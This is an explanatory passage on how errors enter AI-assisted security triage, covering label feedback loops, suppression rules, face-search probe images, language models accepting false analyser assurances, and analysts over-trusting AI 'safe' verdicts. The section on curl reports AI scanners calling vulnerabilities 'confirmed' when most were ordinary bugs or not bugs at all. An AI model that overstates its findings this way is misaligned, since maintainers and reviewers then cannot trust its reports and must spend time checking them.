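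In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used the records of about 31,000 patients to simulate how the loop can develop in a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. The simulation assumed that when the model wrongly predicted death, clinicians who trusted it would withdraw treatment and the patient would die, so the wrong prediction became the recorded outcome. When clinicians fully trusted the model, its false alarm rate kept growing as the researchers updated it. A common summary score, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed stable and did not reveal the increase. The false alarm rate grew much less when clinicians were sceptical.

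Retraining less often only partly solves the problem. In the same simulation, a model that was never updated did better than one retrained on corrupted records, but much worse than one retrained on correct records. Retraining on only the most recent year, which helps when patients or procedures change, was among the worst options once wrong predictions were entering the records.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) state in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that the same results hold when a model's misses become labels, which is the more worrying case in security. Several techniques designed to cope with wrong labels failed against these systematic errors. Partial correction by people did help, and a model whose errors were corrected half of the time deteriorated less than a model with half as many errors and no correction. However, the simulation picked the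 corrected errors at random, while real reviewers are likely to catch the obvious ones and miss the hard ones.

Wrong verdicts can be easier to correct in a SOC than in a hospital, where a doctor who acts on a wrong prediction may make it come true. An analyst who accepts a wrong "safe" verdict on an attack changes only the record, so the SOC can correct the label if someone discovers the attack later.

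Until then, good overall results can hide the problem. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) repeatedly retrained image classifiers on growing collections of data, partly labelled by the models themselves. Over 90 rounds, average accuracy rose by about 2%, but a built-in tendency to label too many pictures as dogs grew stronger. In a SOC, a detector could likewise improve on common attacks while getting worse at a rare one.

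### Cases that never receive a label

If nobody reviews the cases an AI clears, nobody corrects the labels on those it misses. The system may store these misses as "safe" or leave them out of the training data, and either way the model isn't trained to correct them. In the example, none of the 100 misses would be recorded as misses, so measured recall would be 100%.

An analyst who sees only flagged cases can correct false alarms but not misses, so every correction pushes the model to flag less. For example, analysts will mainly teach Microsoft's email agent about harmless emails that it called malicious, unless someone looks for mistakes in the reports it closed.

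Feedback can also misrepresent how common threats are. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a tool that removes false alarms before triage. Its labels came from two groups of analysts who had examined a selected sample of alerts. Malicious alerts made up 1.4% of one group's labels and 3.1% of the other's. After the developers adjusted for how the alerts had been selected, the shares fell to 0.15% and 1.2%. Such an adjustment can correct the proportions but can't supply examples of a threat that nobody examined.

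### Thresholds, exclusions and suppression rules

Many detectors score each item and raise an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. A common way to set the threshold is to run the detector over a period believed to be free of attacks and take the highest score. Moon and colleagues note that the amount of data then determines the false alarm rate. If the period contains N harmless items, each new harmless item has a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding the threshold, provided old and new items are alike. Among 100,000 new harmless items, a threshold based on 99,999 earlier ones gives one false alarm on average, and a threshold based on 999 gives 100. When Moon and colleagues set one detector's threshold on smaller samples from the same day, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its scores had not changed.

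The same method can hide attacks. If an intruder was already active during the supposedly clean period, their activity may have produced the highest score. The threshold will then be too high for the detector to flag similar activity in future.

The choice of threshold also affects feedback. In the 2022 hospital simulation, the threshold with the best initial balance of precision and recall had a false alarm rate of 19%. Adam and colleagues preferred one that scored slightly worse at first but had a 9% rate, which meant fewer wrong labels and a better model in the long run. Where the errors that enter the records are misses, as in a SOC, the same reasoning favours a lower threshold, despite the extra false alarms.

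An exclusion stops the software from examining certain files, senders or machines, while a suppression rule lets it examine them but hides or closes the alerts. People often have a good reason for adding either, such as a backup program that sets off the same false alarm every night. But Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who respond to a constant stream of low-value alerts with blanket suppression rules, which leave blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit.

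If a detector catches 90% of the threats it examines, but 5% of all threats fall under an exclusion, its real recall is 85.5%. Its reports will still show 90%, because the excluded cases produce no verdicts, no work for reviewers and no labels for retraining. People soon complain about false alarms when a threshold is too low, but an overly broad exclusion reduces the number of alerts, so they have little reason to question it until they discover an attack some other way.

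### Better labels and safer settings

Arp and colleagues recommend checking labels by hand wherever possible, for instance by investigating false alarms or a random sample. Software can help choose which labels to check. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an algorithm picked out labels that looked wrong and people then reviewed them. The algorithm looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It is a poor tool against the feedback loop because an accepted "safe" verdict matches the model's own prediction, so the algorithm will tend to pass over it. A SOC therefore also needs to check a sample chosen independently of the model's predictions.

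Some cases will remain doubtful even after someone checks them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* excluded such cases when it measured corrected accuracy, but Arp and colleagues warn against removing them from test data. Their advice suits security better, because a detector will have to classify doubtful cases in use and its score should reflect them.

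Using several labellers reduces errors if they work independently. Suppose two people each wrongly label half of the 100 missed threats "safe", and the system stores that label only if both agree. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 25 wrong labels remain instead of 50. If both have seen the AI's verdict and are inclined to follow it, the number will be closer to 50. At least some labels should therefore come from people who haven't seen the verdict, who may still misjudge a difficult case but won't be copying the model. This takes extra time, so a SOC might do it for a sample and keep those cases for testing.

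*REFINE* points out that analysts may legitimately label the same alert differently because they have different information or standards. Recording the reason for each label lets a team tell a difference in policy from an error.

Recording how each label was made also helps developers separate cases an analyst investigated from those where the analyst merely accepted the model's verdict. Before retraining the model in their 2020 simulation, Adam and colleagues discarded records it might have corrupted, which slowed the growth of false alarms. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, likewise suggests removing outcomes that a hospital model may have influenced. A SOC that discarded every unchecked "safe" verdict would lose most of its harmless examples, so it would need independently labelled cases to replace them. Arp and colleagues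 also suggest waiting to label cases until the ground truth is stable, which gives missed attacks time to come to light but delays the model's learning about new ones.

To set a threshold, a team can decide how many false alarms it can handle and then collect enough harmless data to meet that limit, instead of accepting whatever rate a short trial produces. It should repeat the calculation when the network or the model changes.

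Exclusions and suppression rules should be as narrow as possible and have a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date. If everyone forgets about a rule, its expiry brings back the false alarms and someone notices, so the blind spot doesn't become permanent. Where the software allows it, the detector should keep scoring the affected cases without raising alerts, so that the owner can check what the rule has hidden before renewing it.

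## Wrong or missing information supplied at the time of use

A detector with good training labels and sensible settings can still return a wrong verdict if people give it wrong or incomplete information about a particular case, such as the wrong photograph to search for, an alert with some of its logs missing, or a mistaken remark that someone has already checked a server. This can happen even when the model processes the information correctly. Such a mistake usually affects only one case, but it is hard to catch because the reviewer often has only the same faulty information to check the verdict against.

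### Photographs of the wrong face

A police face search compares the detective's photograph, called the probe image, with a database of mugshots or driving licence photographs. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, scores how closely the probe's numbers match those of every stored face, and returns the 50 or 200 highest-scoring people in order. If the person sought is not in the database, the software still ranks whoever looks most like them first, and the list may look just like one from a successful search.

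Setting a minimum score shortens the list but does not solve the problem. Suppose only one in a million comparisons between two different people passes the minimum. If the database holds N people, none of them the person sought, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one wrong candidate is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

That is about 10% for 100,000 people and 63% for a million. A larger database is more likely to contain both the right person and a stranger who could pass for them. The examiner is supposed to reject the strangers by comparing each candidate with the probe, which works only if the probe shows the right face.

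Georgetown Law's *Clare Garvie (L'15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology Continues Groundbreaking Work on Police Facial Recognition* describes a case from Garvie's 2019 investigation of police practice. In 2017 a camera in a New York shop recorded a man apparently stealing beer, but the picture was blurred and showed only part of his face, and a search with it found nothing useful. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. They picked someone from the resulting list and later arrested him. He may have been the thief, but the software had ranked people by their likeness to Harrelson, and the detectives could compare them with the thief only by using the original picture, which had been too poor for a useful search.

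New York detectives also edited photographs to make them more like mugshots. They pasted a model's lips over a suspect's open mouth, replaced closed eyes with someone else's open ones, and mirrored half a face to make a whole one. The software scores the invented parts along with the real ones, so a candidate could get a score of 95% when only 60% of the face came from the original. An examiner who compares the candidate with the edited picture will see the same false likeness. Garvie therefore recommended that examiners use the unedited original, and that police follow up a candidate only if two analysts independently choose it.

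In 2019 at least half a dozen US police departments allowed face recognition searches with sketches based on a witness's description, where there is no original photograph to go back to. Klum, Han, Jain and Klare had tested searches with sketches in 2013, using software from Cognitec, a company that advertised its product for this use. The software returned 200 candidates from a database of 10,000, and the right person was among them in 4.1% or 6.7% of searches, depending on the type of sketch. Choosing 200 people at random would have succeeded 2% of the time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran an easier test in 2014, with sketches by an artist who could see the person's photograph. Five leading algorithms still left the right person out of the top 50 in 73% to 82% of searches.

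Departments set their own conflicting rules for probes. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department told its staff to use photographs of real people. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, doubted that sketches would work but allowed them anyway. Three years later there was little sign of a reliable common standard. Security Management's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies* reported in December 2022 that Garvie's follow-up study found both the technology and the procedures still too weak for police to rely on.

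Nobody knows how often bad probe images mislead detectives. New York police recorded 2,878 arrests after face searches between October 2011 and April 2017, but their figures do not separate ordinary photographs from edited ones or look-alikes. Wrongful arrests show that false matches can do serious harm, but not how many of those matches began with a bad probe. Better algorithms have made searches with poor photographs more accurate, but they can't recover a face that isn't in the probe.

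### An alert without its logs

Missing information can be as damaging as wrong information. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) compared language models' verdicts on the same alert before and after an investigation of the logs. The researchers invented an alert that contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with half an hour of logs from a test web server. One set of logs covered an attack that included scanning the server and guessing passwords, and the other covered a period without attacks. Four fairly small models judged each case 100 times as malicious, benign or uncertain.

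In the simple version, the model received the alert and an overview of the network logs, which gave the number of events, the most common warnings and the busiest addresses. In the full version, the model started with the same information and first chose up to four prepared database queries. It could add one query of its own and had to pick keywords to search for in the server's text logs. Software ran the searches, a second call to the model summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict or sent the case back for one more round.

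| Model | Attack called malicious, overview only | Attack called malicious, full investigation | Harmless case called benign, overview only | Harmless case called benign, full investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

With only the overview, no model identified the attack in any run. Eilertsen and colleagues write that the models classified it as benign, but their figures show 264 "uncertain" verdicts and 136 "benign" ones. The difference matters because an analyst would probably look at a case marked uncertain but might never open one marked benign. With the full investigation, the models identified the attack in 370 of 400 runs and classified it as benign in only seven.

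The models gave uncertain verdicts more often on the harmless logs. In 400 runs, they wrongly labelled these logs malicious only twice, but gave an uncertain verdict 172 times. GPT-5-mini identified the attack in every run, but its verdict on the harmless case was always uncertain, even though it requested a second round of searches in 98 of 100 runs. A SOC that used it this way would still have to review every harmless alert.

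The full version had more evidence than the simple version as well as a step-by-step structure, so the improvement can't be credited to the structure alone. The clearest clue was 286 failed logins by one user, which the keyword search found in text logs that the simple version never received. The instructions also listed repeated login failures as something to look for. Testing the structure alone would require giving both versions the same logs. The 100 runs covered only one attack, so they show how consistent each model is, but not how well it would handle a different attack.

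The experiment also suggests what happens when someone attaches the wrong logs. The harmless logs came from the attacked server at a different time, so an analyst who chose the wrong half hour would give the models much the same material. Three of the four models would usually call it benign, which would be true of the logs even though the server had been attacked. The system could not correct the mistake because the models had no way to request logs from another period.

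### Assurances that a model accepts

People can also give a model a false claim along with complete evidence. *Trusting the Tool*, from October 2026, tested how language models respond to such claims when they look for security flaws in program code. The models judged pairs of functions (short units of code), one with a known flaw and one after programmers had fixed it. With the code they received notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. There were six conditions:

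- no notes
- all the analyser's notes, all true
- only true notes about the lines that the fix changed
- only true notes about other lines
- a false assurance that a missing safety check was present
- a false alarm that an existing check was missing

The study attached false assurances to flawed functions and false alarms to fixed ones. A model could disprove either by reading the code. The study used 916 pairs and eleven model configurations from four vendors.

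Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. False assurances had a larger, harmful effect. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when it had true notes about the relevant lines, but 64% when it had false assurances about them. Four of seven newer models also found significantly fewer flaws, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model, and sometimes raised it. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, because the alarms directed it to the right line, where it found the check.

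To compare the two effects, the researchers calculated how much further false assurances move verdicts towards "safe" than false alarms move them towards "vulnerable":

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

P(safe | false assurance) is the share of "safe" verdicts among functions with a false assurance, and the other terms are defined the same way. The first bracket covers flawed functions and the second covers fixed ones. A model that followed both kinds of claim equally would score zero. The seven newer models averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances moved their verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

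The likely reason is that the models look for what an alarm says is missing but accept an assurance without checking it. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When asked to check every claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually spot a false assurance but often didn't try. The prompt gave it some reason to trust the analysis by describing it as exact for the function's code, but that description applied to alarms too, so it doesn't explain the difference.

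Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording each assurance as a claim "to verify" raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on new functions only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the cited line of code next to each claim made no difference, even when the line contradicted the claim. Removing all assurances didn't help either, and it lowered recall by 10 points when the notes were true.

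The most successful method used a separate call to the model to check each claim against the code, then showed the refuted claims to the model making the final judgement. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering accuracy when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which could be due to chance. In earlier trials, silently removing the refuted claims helped less than showing them as refuted.

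People often give AI tools similar assurances. An employee may say that an unusual login was their own, or an analyst may note that a suspicious address belongs to the company's penetration testers, who attack its systems with permission. The study did not test claims by people, but it is plausible that models would accept them as readily. *Trusting the Tool* cites work by Shahriar and colleagues in which the cues that influenced all eight models tested included a note that an earlier analysis had marked code as safe or vulnerable.

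If 5% of threats came with a mistaken assurance, and recall on those fell from 75% to 64%, overall recall would fall by only about half a percentage point. But people give assurances about things they no longer worry about, so nobody else may check those cases. An analyst may also take the model's "safe" verdict as confirmation of the assurance, when the model has only repeated it.

A mistaken assurance may therefore be more dangerous than a missing log. In the Norwegian experiment, models with too little evidence were uncertain about the attack in about two-thirds of runs. That uncertainty would send the case to a person, whereas a false assurance makes the model more likely to reach a verdict that closes the case. A triage system should record who gave an assurance and on what grounds, and check it separately before the model uses it, for example by looking up the address in the penetration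 testers' schedule.

### Vulnerability reports that nobody checked

People also pass on AI alarms without checking them. The best record of the consequences comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. Outsiders report possible vulnerabilities to curl's security team, and until early 2026 they could earn a reward, known as a bug bounty, for real ones. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes the team's work. Assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved more than one of the team's seven members.

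The bounty had always attracted a few people who ran a scanner and sent in the results without analysis. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg wrote in January 2024 that such reports had never been a big problem. Language models then made long, alarming reports almost effortless to write. Some senders surely only hoped for money, but others believed what they sent. In a talk that LWN, a free software news site, covered in 2026, Stenberg said that many people sincerely expect ChatGPT to find a real flaw whenever they ask for one, and feel they ought to report the result.

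These people over-trust an AI's verdict and then pass bad information to curl's team. Their detailed reports appear to come from someone who has studied the code, and do not show how little checking was done. The team can respond faster when it knows the source. Muffett, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, quotes Stenberg on a reporter who mentioned using Google's Bard chatbot, which let the team close the report quickly. In May 2025 curl began asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and banning those whose reports it judged to be "AI slop". According to a message from Stenberg that Willison (2025) reproduces, the project had not by then received a single valid security report made with AI help.

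The curl project continued to receive many bad reports. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, December 20, 2025) counts twelve submissions in one week that month through HackerOne, the platform curl used for reports, and none described a confirmed vulnerability. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that seven more arrived within sixteen hours in January. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026 to remove the incentive for bad reports.

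Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April slop was no longer a problem, although nearly all reports now involved AI. About 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as many as before AI became common. Ending the bounty may have helped, but better AI models were probably the main reason, since developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

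The curl team's workload did not fall when the quality of reports improved. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one report a day in May, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. About 43% of reports during the year described ordinary bugs that were not vulnerabilities, so a typical week's seven reports would include one vulnerability, three ordinary bugs and three that were neither. Each real vulnerability also needs a patch and a public explanation. The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Since October 26 it has asked people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, so that others can help assess them. Stenberg accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

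AI reports can still overstate what they find. In May someone scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that examines important free software, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team had recently raised its standard for a vulnerability, which partly explains the low confirmation rate. Dismissing such reports unread would also be a mistake, because in September the same scanner had found one of the worst flaws in curl for years.

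Stenberg has also noticed very detailed duplicate reports. They could easily come from different people using similar models, so a second report of the same flaw is not necessarily independent confirmation.

He now asks reporters to begin with a short explanation in their own words and to include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. Someone who can't write the explanation doesn't yet understand the finding well enough to send it. The reproducer lets the team test the claim without relying on the AI's account, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour is a vulnerability. The November findings came with reproducers, and most were still ordinary bugs. To tell the difference, the reporter has to read curl's documentation and consider whether anyone would use curl that way. When reporters skip this step, the team has to do it.

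## Believing a wrong all-clear

A wrong "safe" verdict doesn't prompt a reviewer to check anything, unlike a mistaken vulnerability report, which at least gives maintainers such as curl's a claim to test. The threat ends up among many harmless cases with the same label, and often nobody looks at it again.

Threats are rare among cleared cases, and a better detector makes them rarer. Suppose 12% of the emails that employees report are malicious, and an AI agent flags 80% of the malicious ones, but one in five of its flags is a false alarm. Only about 2.7% of the emails it clears are malicious. An analyst who reads all the cleared emails will find the agent right about 36 times out of 37, and will soon expect it to be right the next time.

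Flags also affect how analysts divide their attention. An analyst with too little time will sensibly spend most of it on the emails the agent flags as malicious and only glance at the rest.

Checking a verdict also takes more work than agreeing with it. An analyst who doubts a "safe" verdict has to search the sender's address, the links and the attachments for something the agent missed. Most of these searches find nothing, so skipping them saves time every day.

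### Microsoft's trial with planted mistakes

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured how often analysts accept wrong verdicts from Microsoft's phishing agent. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial used 167 security analysts from outside the company, after leaving out 13 others with very low scores. Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not, one at a time and without going back. For each email they could open a folder with a screenshot, the text, the links and cleaned copies of any attachments. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

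- 52 controls, who got the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI
- 56 analysts who saw the agent's verdict on each email, could open its explanation, and got the flagged emails first
- 59 analysts who also got the flagged emails first, but did not know about the agent or see its verdicts

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes to study over-trust. For ten of the malicious emails, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless message. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 email got the explanation for a real one. Bono gave five harmless emails a false "malicious" verdict in much the same way.

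Every queue held one planted miss, one planted false alarm, four malicious emails that the agent had correctly flagged, and 19 harmless ones it had correctly cleared. The agent thus seemed to catch 80% of malicious emails, and 80% of its flags were right. Bono describes these figures as close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples. Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that "malicious" was right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" about 95%.

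| Type of email | Called malicious by analysts who saw verdicts | Called malicious by controls |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the threats it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17% of such threats. Each person had only one such email, so the percentages represent about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The true difference could plausibly be from 12 to 46 percentage points, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the observed difference.

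Deference also reduced false alarms. The control group called 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious, while analysts who saw the verdicts called only 14% malicious. Both groups may have looked at the same suspicious detail in a newsletter, but many analysts dismissed it because of the "not malicious" label, and they were usually right to do so.

Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's alarms. They spent 53% more time on each malicious email than controls did, which supports that conclusion. But with one planted false alarm per person, the trial could easily have missed a 20-point difference. The five emails evidently looked suspicious anyway, since nearly half the controls called them malicious without seeing a verdict.

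Some of the effect on missed threats may come from the sorting. Controls could meet the email at any point in the queue, but analysts with the agent always met it after the five flagged ones, when they may have felt that the dangerous part was over. Tiredness explains little of the effect, because the email's average position was 13th for controls and between 15th and 16th for the others. The group with a sorted queue and no verdicts could have shown whether sorting contributed, but Bono reports that group's results only for productivity.

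The planted misses were probably easier to catch than real ones. The agent had originally classified all ten emails as malicious, and controls caught most of them. Emails that the agent misclassifies on its own are likely harder for people too, so analysts would probably catch fewer than 54% of them.

### Whether to read what the agent cleared

Bono supports Microsoft's practice of letting the agent close the emails it clears. Analysts tend to agree with the agent's clearances anyway, so Bono sees little benefit in showing them these emails, and skipping them saves a lot of time. With an agent that made no mistakes, analysts who read only flagged emails found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as controls. When the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, 80% of its flags were correct, and one email in five was malicious, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, 83% of the gain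 came from leaving the cleared emails unread.

If analysts read the whole queue, the trial's results give a combined recall for a person and an AI of 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.54, or about 0.81. The same formula gives 0.82 for controls. If analysts never see the cleared emails, the second term disappears and recall is 0.70. Bono reports 0.79 for controls, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't exactly reproduce the paper's estimates.

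The table extends the calculation to 1,000 reported emails, 200 of them malicious. Bono did not test the arrangements in its last two rows.

| Arrangement | Emails read by analysts | Threats caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 harmless emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 1,000 | 164 | 285 |
| Analysts see the verdicts and read everything | 1,000 | 162 | 128 |
| Analysts read only flagged emails | 200 | 141 | 22 |
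| The agent decides alone | 0 | 160 | 40 |
| The agent's flags stand, and analysts read only cleared emails | 800 | 182 | 146 |

Reading the cleared emails as well as the flagged ones catches about 22 more threats, because reviewers still found 54% of the planted misses. However, reviewers must read 800 more emails, and they raise about five false alarms for each extra threat they catch. At the 12% base rate of Bono's original sample, they would read roughly 70 emails and raise nine false alarms for each extra threat. If each email took a minute, finding one attack would take a little over an hour. Some organisations can't spare that time, but it seems worthwhile for one where a single stolen password could open the whole network. "Little benefit" is therefore too strong a conclusion from these results.

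Bono also argues that hiding cleared emails costs no protection, because the fall in recall was not statistically significant. When the agent made mistakes, average recall was 0.70 with hidden emails and 0.79 for controls, a gap that shrank to 4 points after an adjustment for experience. One of Bono's research questions was whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual work. A trial of this size can't show that it did, and the best estimate lies outside the limit. The 77% improvement in accuracy in the paper's abstract assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. It falls to 48% when the agent errs. (Both percentages refer to the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are right.)

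The fourth row is the strongest evidence in the table against having people check everything. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts and read the whole queue caught only about two more threats than the agent alone and raised 88 more false alarms. They caught 22 threats the agent had cleared but dismissed 19 it had correctly flagged.

The arrangement in the last row reverses Microsoft's, which avoids that loss and catches the most threats. That result depends on analysts staying just as alert when they read only cleared emails, which is doubtful because so few of those emails are malicious. The arrangement also lets the agent act on every false alarm, so it might delete a real invoice from a customer.

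### How much of the deference was rational

Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. If p is the probability that an email is malicious, calling it malicious earns 4p points on average and calling it harmless earns 1 − p. To maximise their average score, analysts should therefore call an email malicious when 4p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 20%.

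Bono had said that "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, so a cleared email started with a 5% chance of being malicious, or odds of 1 to 19. To reach the 20% threshold, or odds of 1 to 4, the analyst needed evidence 4.75 times (19/4) as likely in a malicious email as in a harmless one. Controls saw no verdicts, so a control who knew that one email in five was malicious would have started at that threshold and needed only evidence that was more likely in a malicious email than in a harmless one.

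By this standard, analysts deferred slightly too little. Copying every verdict would have earned 35 of 40 points, while analysts who saw the verdicts averaged about 33 and controls about 29. On the 20 cleared emails, copying would have earned 19 points. Compared with copying, the analysts gained 2.2 points on these emails by catching planted misses but lost 2.7 by calling harmless emails malicious.

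A signal detection calculation supports the same conclusion. On the emails the agent cleared, sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell malicious emails from harmless ones, works out at about 1.3 for controls and 1.2 for analysts who saw the verdicts. The main difference was that analysts who saw the verdicts had a higher threshold for calling an email malicious. They seem to have done so once the evidence favoured it by about 1.8 to 1, far below the ideal threshold of 4.75 to 1. An analyst with the same sensitivity and the ideal threshold would have caught only about 23% of the planted misses. The calculation is rough because it treats 56 people as one, but it suggests that the scoring would have justified even more misses.

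The pay gave analysts a further reason to defer. Bono ranked people on accuracy multiplied by speed, and paid the top tenth $85 and most of the rest $35. Searching 20 cleared emails for one possible mistake would slow an analyst down.

The same behaviour may not be sensible at work. Bono chose four to one because a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, but the real ratio may be far higher. At 19 to one, the threshold drops to 5%, and an analyst should call a cleared email malicious if any evidence suggests it is. Analysts who behaved like those in the trial would then accept far too many clearances. An organisation that rewards its analysts for closing cases quickly encourages them to do this, even if its policy calls for vigilance.

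### Airport screeners and explosives detectors

At many airports, software checks the X-ray image for explosives and draws a red frame around anything suspicious. A bag without a frame has in effect received an all-clear for explosives, but the screener still has to look for guns, knives and any bombs the software missed.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 professional screeners on bombs built into laptops and other electronic devices. One group worked without a detector, and the other two had one that drew a frame around 12 of 16 bombs and in 9% of harmless images. Screeners missed 60% of the bombs the detector had not framed when the devices lay in separate trays, and 82% when they were inside packed bags.

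These results are worse than those in Microsoft's trial, but they are weaker evidence of over-trust. Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses to over-reliance on the detector, but they do not report how often the group without a detector missed the same four bombs. If that group missed nearly as many, the bombs were simply hard to see. The researchers also call the reliance rational, since only four of the 338 images without a frame contained a bomb. Screeners' answers to a questionnaire about trust did not significantly predict how much they relied on the detector, so asking them would not have identified those who accepted its mistakes.

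Screeners also dismissed many correct alarms, ignoring 42% of the framed bombs in trays and 54% of those in bags. By the recall formula, screener and detector together caught about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, while the detector alone flagged 75%. Screeners missed far more bombs by rejecting true alarms than by accepting false clearances.

Screeners did much better in a later experiment, with a detector that also caught 75% of bombs. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. The bombs were not built into devices, so trained screeners could recognise the wires, battery and detonator. They caught between 90% and 93% of all bombs. Even if they confirmed every correct alarm, they must have caught at least 60% of the bombs the detector missed.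 The two experiments used different screeners and images, but the contrast suggests that people overrule a wrong all-clear mainly when they can see the threat themselves.

The 2025 experiment also found a less obvious kind of false reassurance. In some conditions, the red frame appeared around a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. Screeners missed more knives in these bags, with a difference of about 8 percentage points between conditions. They may have examined the frame, decided it was a false alarm and stopped searching. The detector was not designed to find knives, so its alarm did not indicate whether the rest of the bag was safe. The researchers had warned screeners that this could happen. Students seem to be more vulnerable. In an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, which Huegli and colleagues cite, student volunteers missed most of the knives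 when the frame was in the wrong place. However, that experiment used greyscale images, which make knives harder to spot.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, varied the detector itself. They tested 122 screeners with one of three simulated detectors, and CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for security screening, gives the details:

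| Detector | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Share of alarms that were right | Share of alarms screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall, many false alarms | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Medium recall, few false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Low recall, few false alarms | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners caught 79% to 88% of complete bombs with every detector. With the worst one, they must have caught at least 73% of the bombs it did not flag, so a missing frame did not stop them looking. Screeners needed the detector's help with bare explosives, which have no wires or battery and often look like a harmless block of organic material. The two better detectors improved their results, but they still ignored about half of the first one's correct alarms. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018)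 had found a similar problem with an older type of detector that scans each bag from only one angle.

The last two columns of the table show that screeners followed alarms about as often as alarms were right, although they followed correct alarms more often than false ones. The same habit could be much more harmful at a checkpoint, where, according to CASRA, simulated explosives appear in only 1% to 2% of images, even including test images projected into real bags. If 1% of bags contained explosives, only about 4% of the first detector's alarms would be right.

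The Swiss researchers therefore recommend sending every bag that triggers an alarm to a second search, while screeners keep inspecting all images for what the detector missed. This is close to the last row of the email table. In Microsoft's system, by contrast, the agent's decision to clear an email is final, and a person reviews its alarms. The airport rule protects recall better, but it needs staff who can look at every case. Screeners must check every bag for weapons anyway, so looking for missed bombs adds little work, whereas a SOC has no such reason to open every harmless email.

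Experiments with students are weaker evidence about wrong all-clears than their numbers suggest. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners accepted an aid's "no target" message more often than students did. The aid never missed a target, so every such message was correct, and the screeners may just have been better at recognising a harmless bag rather than more prone to over-trust.

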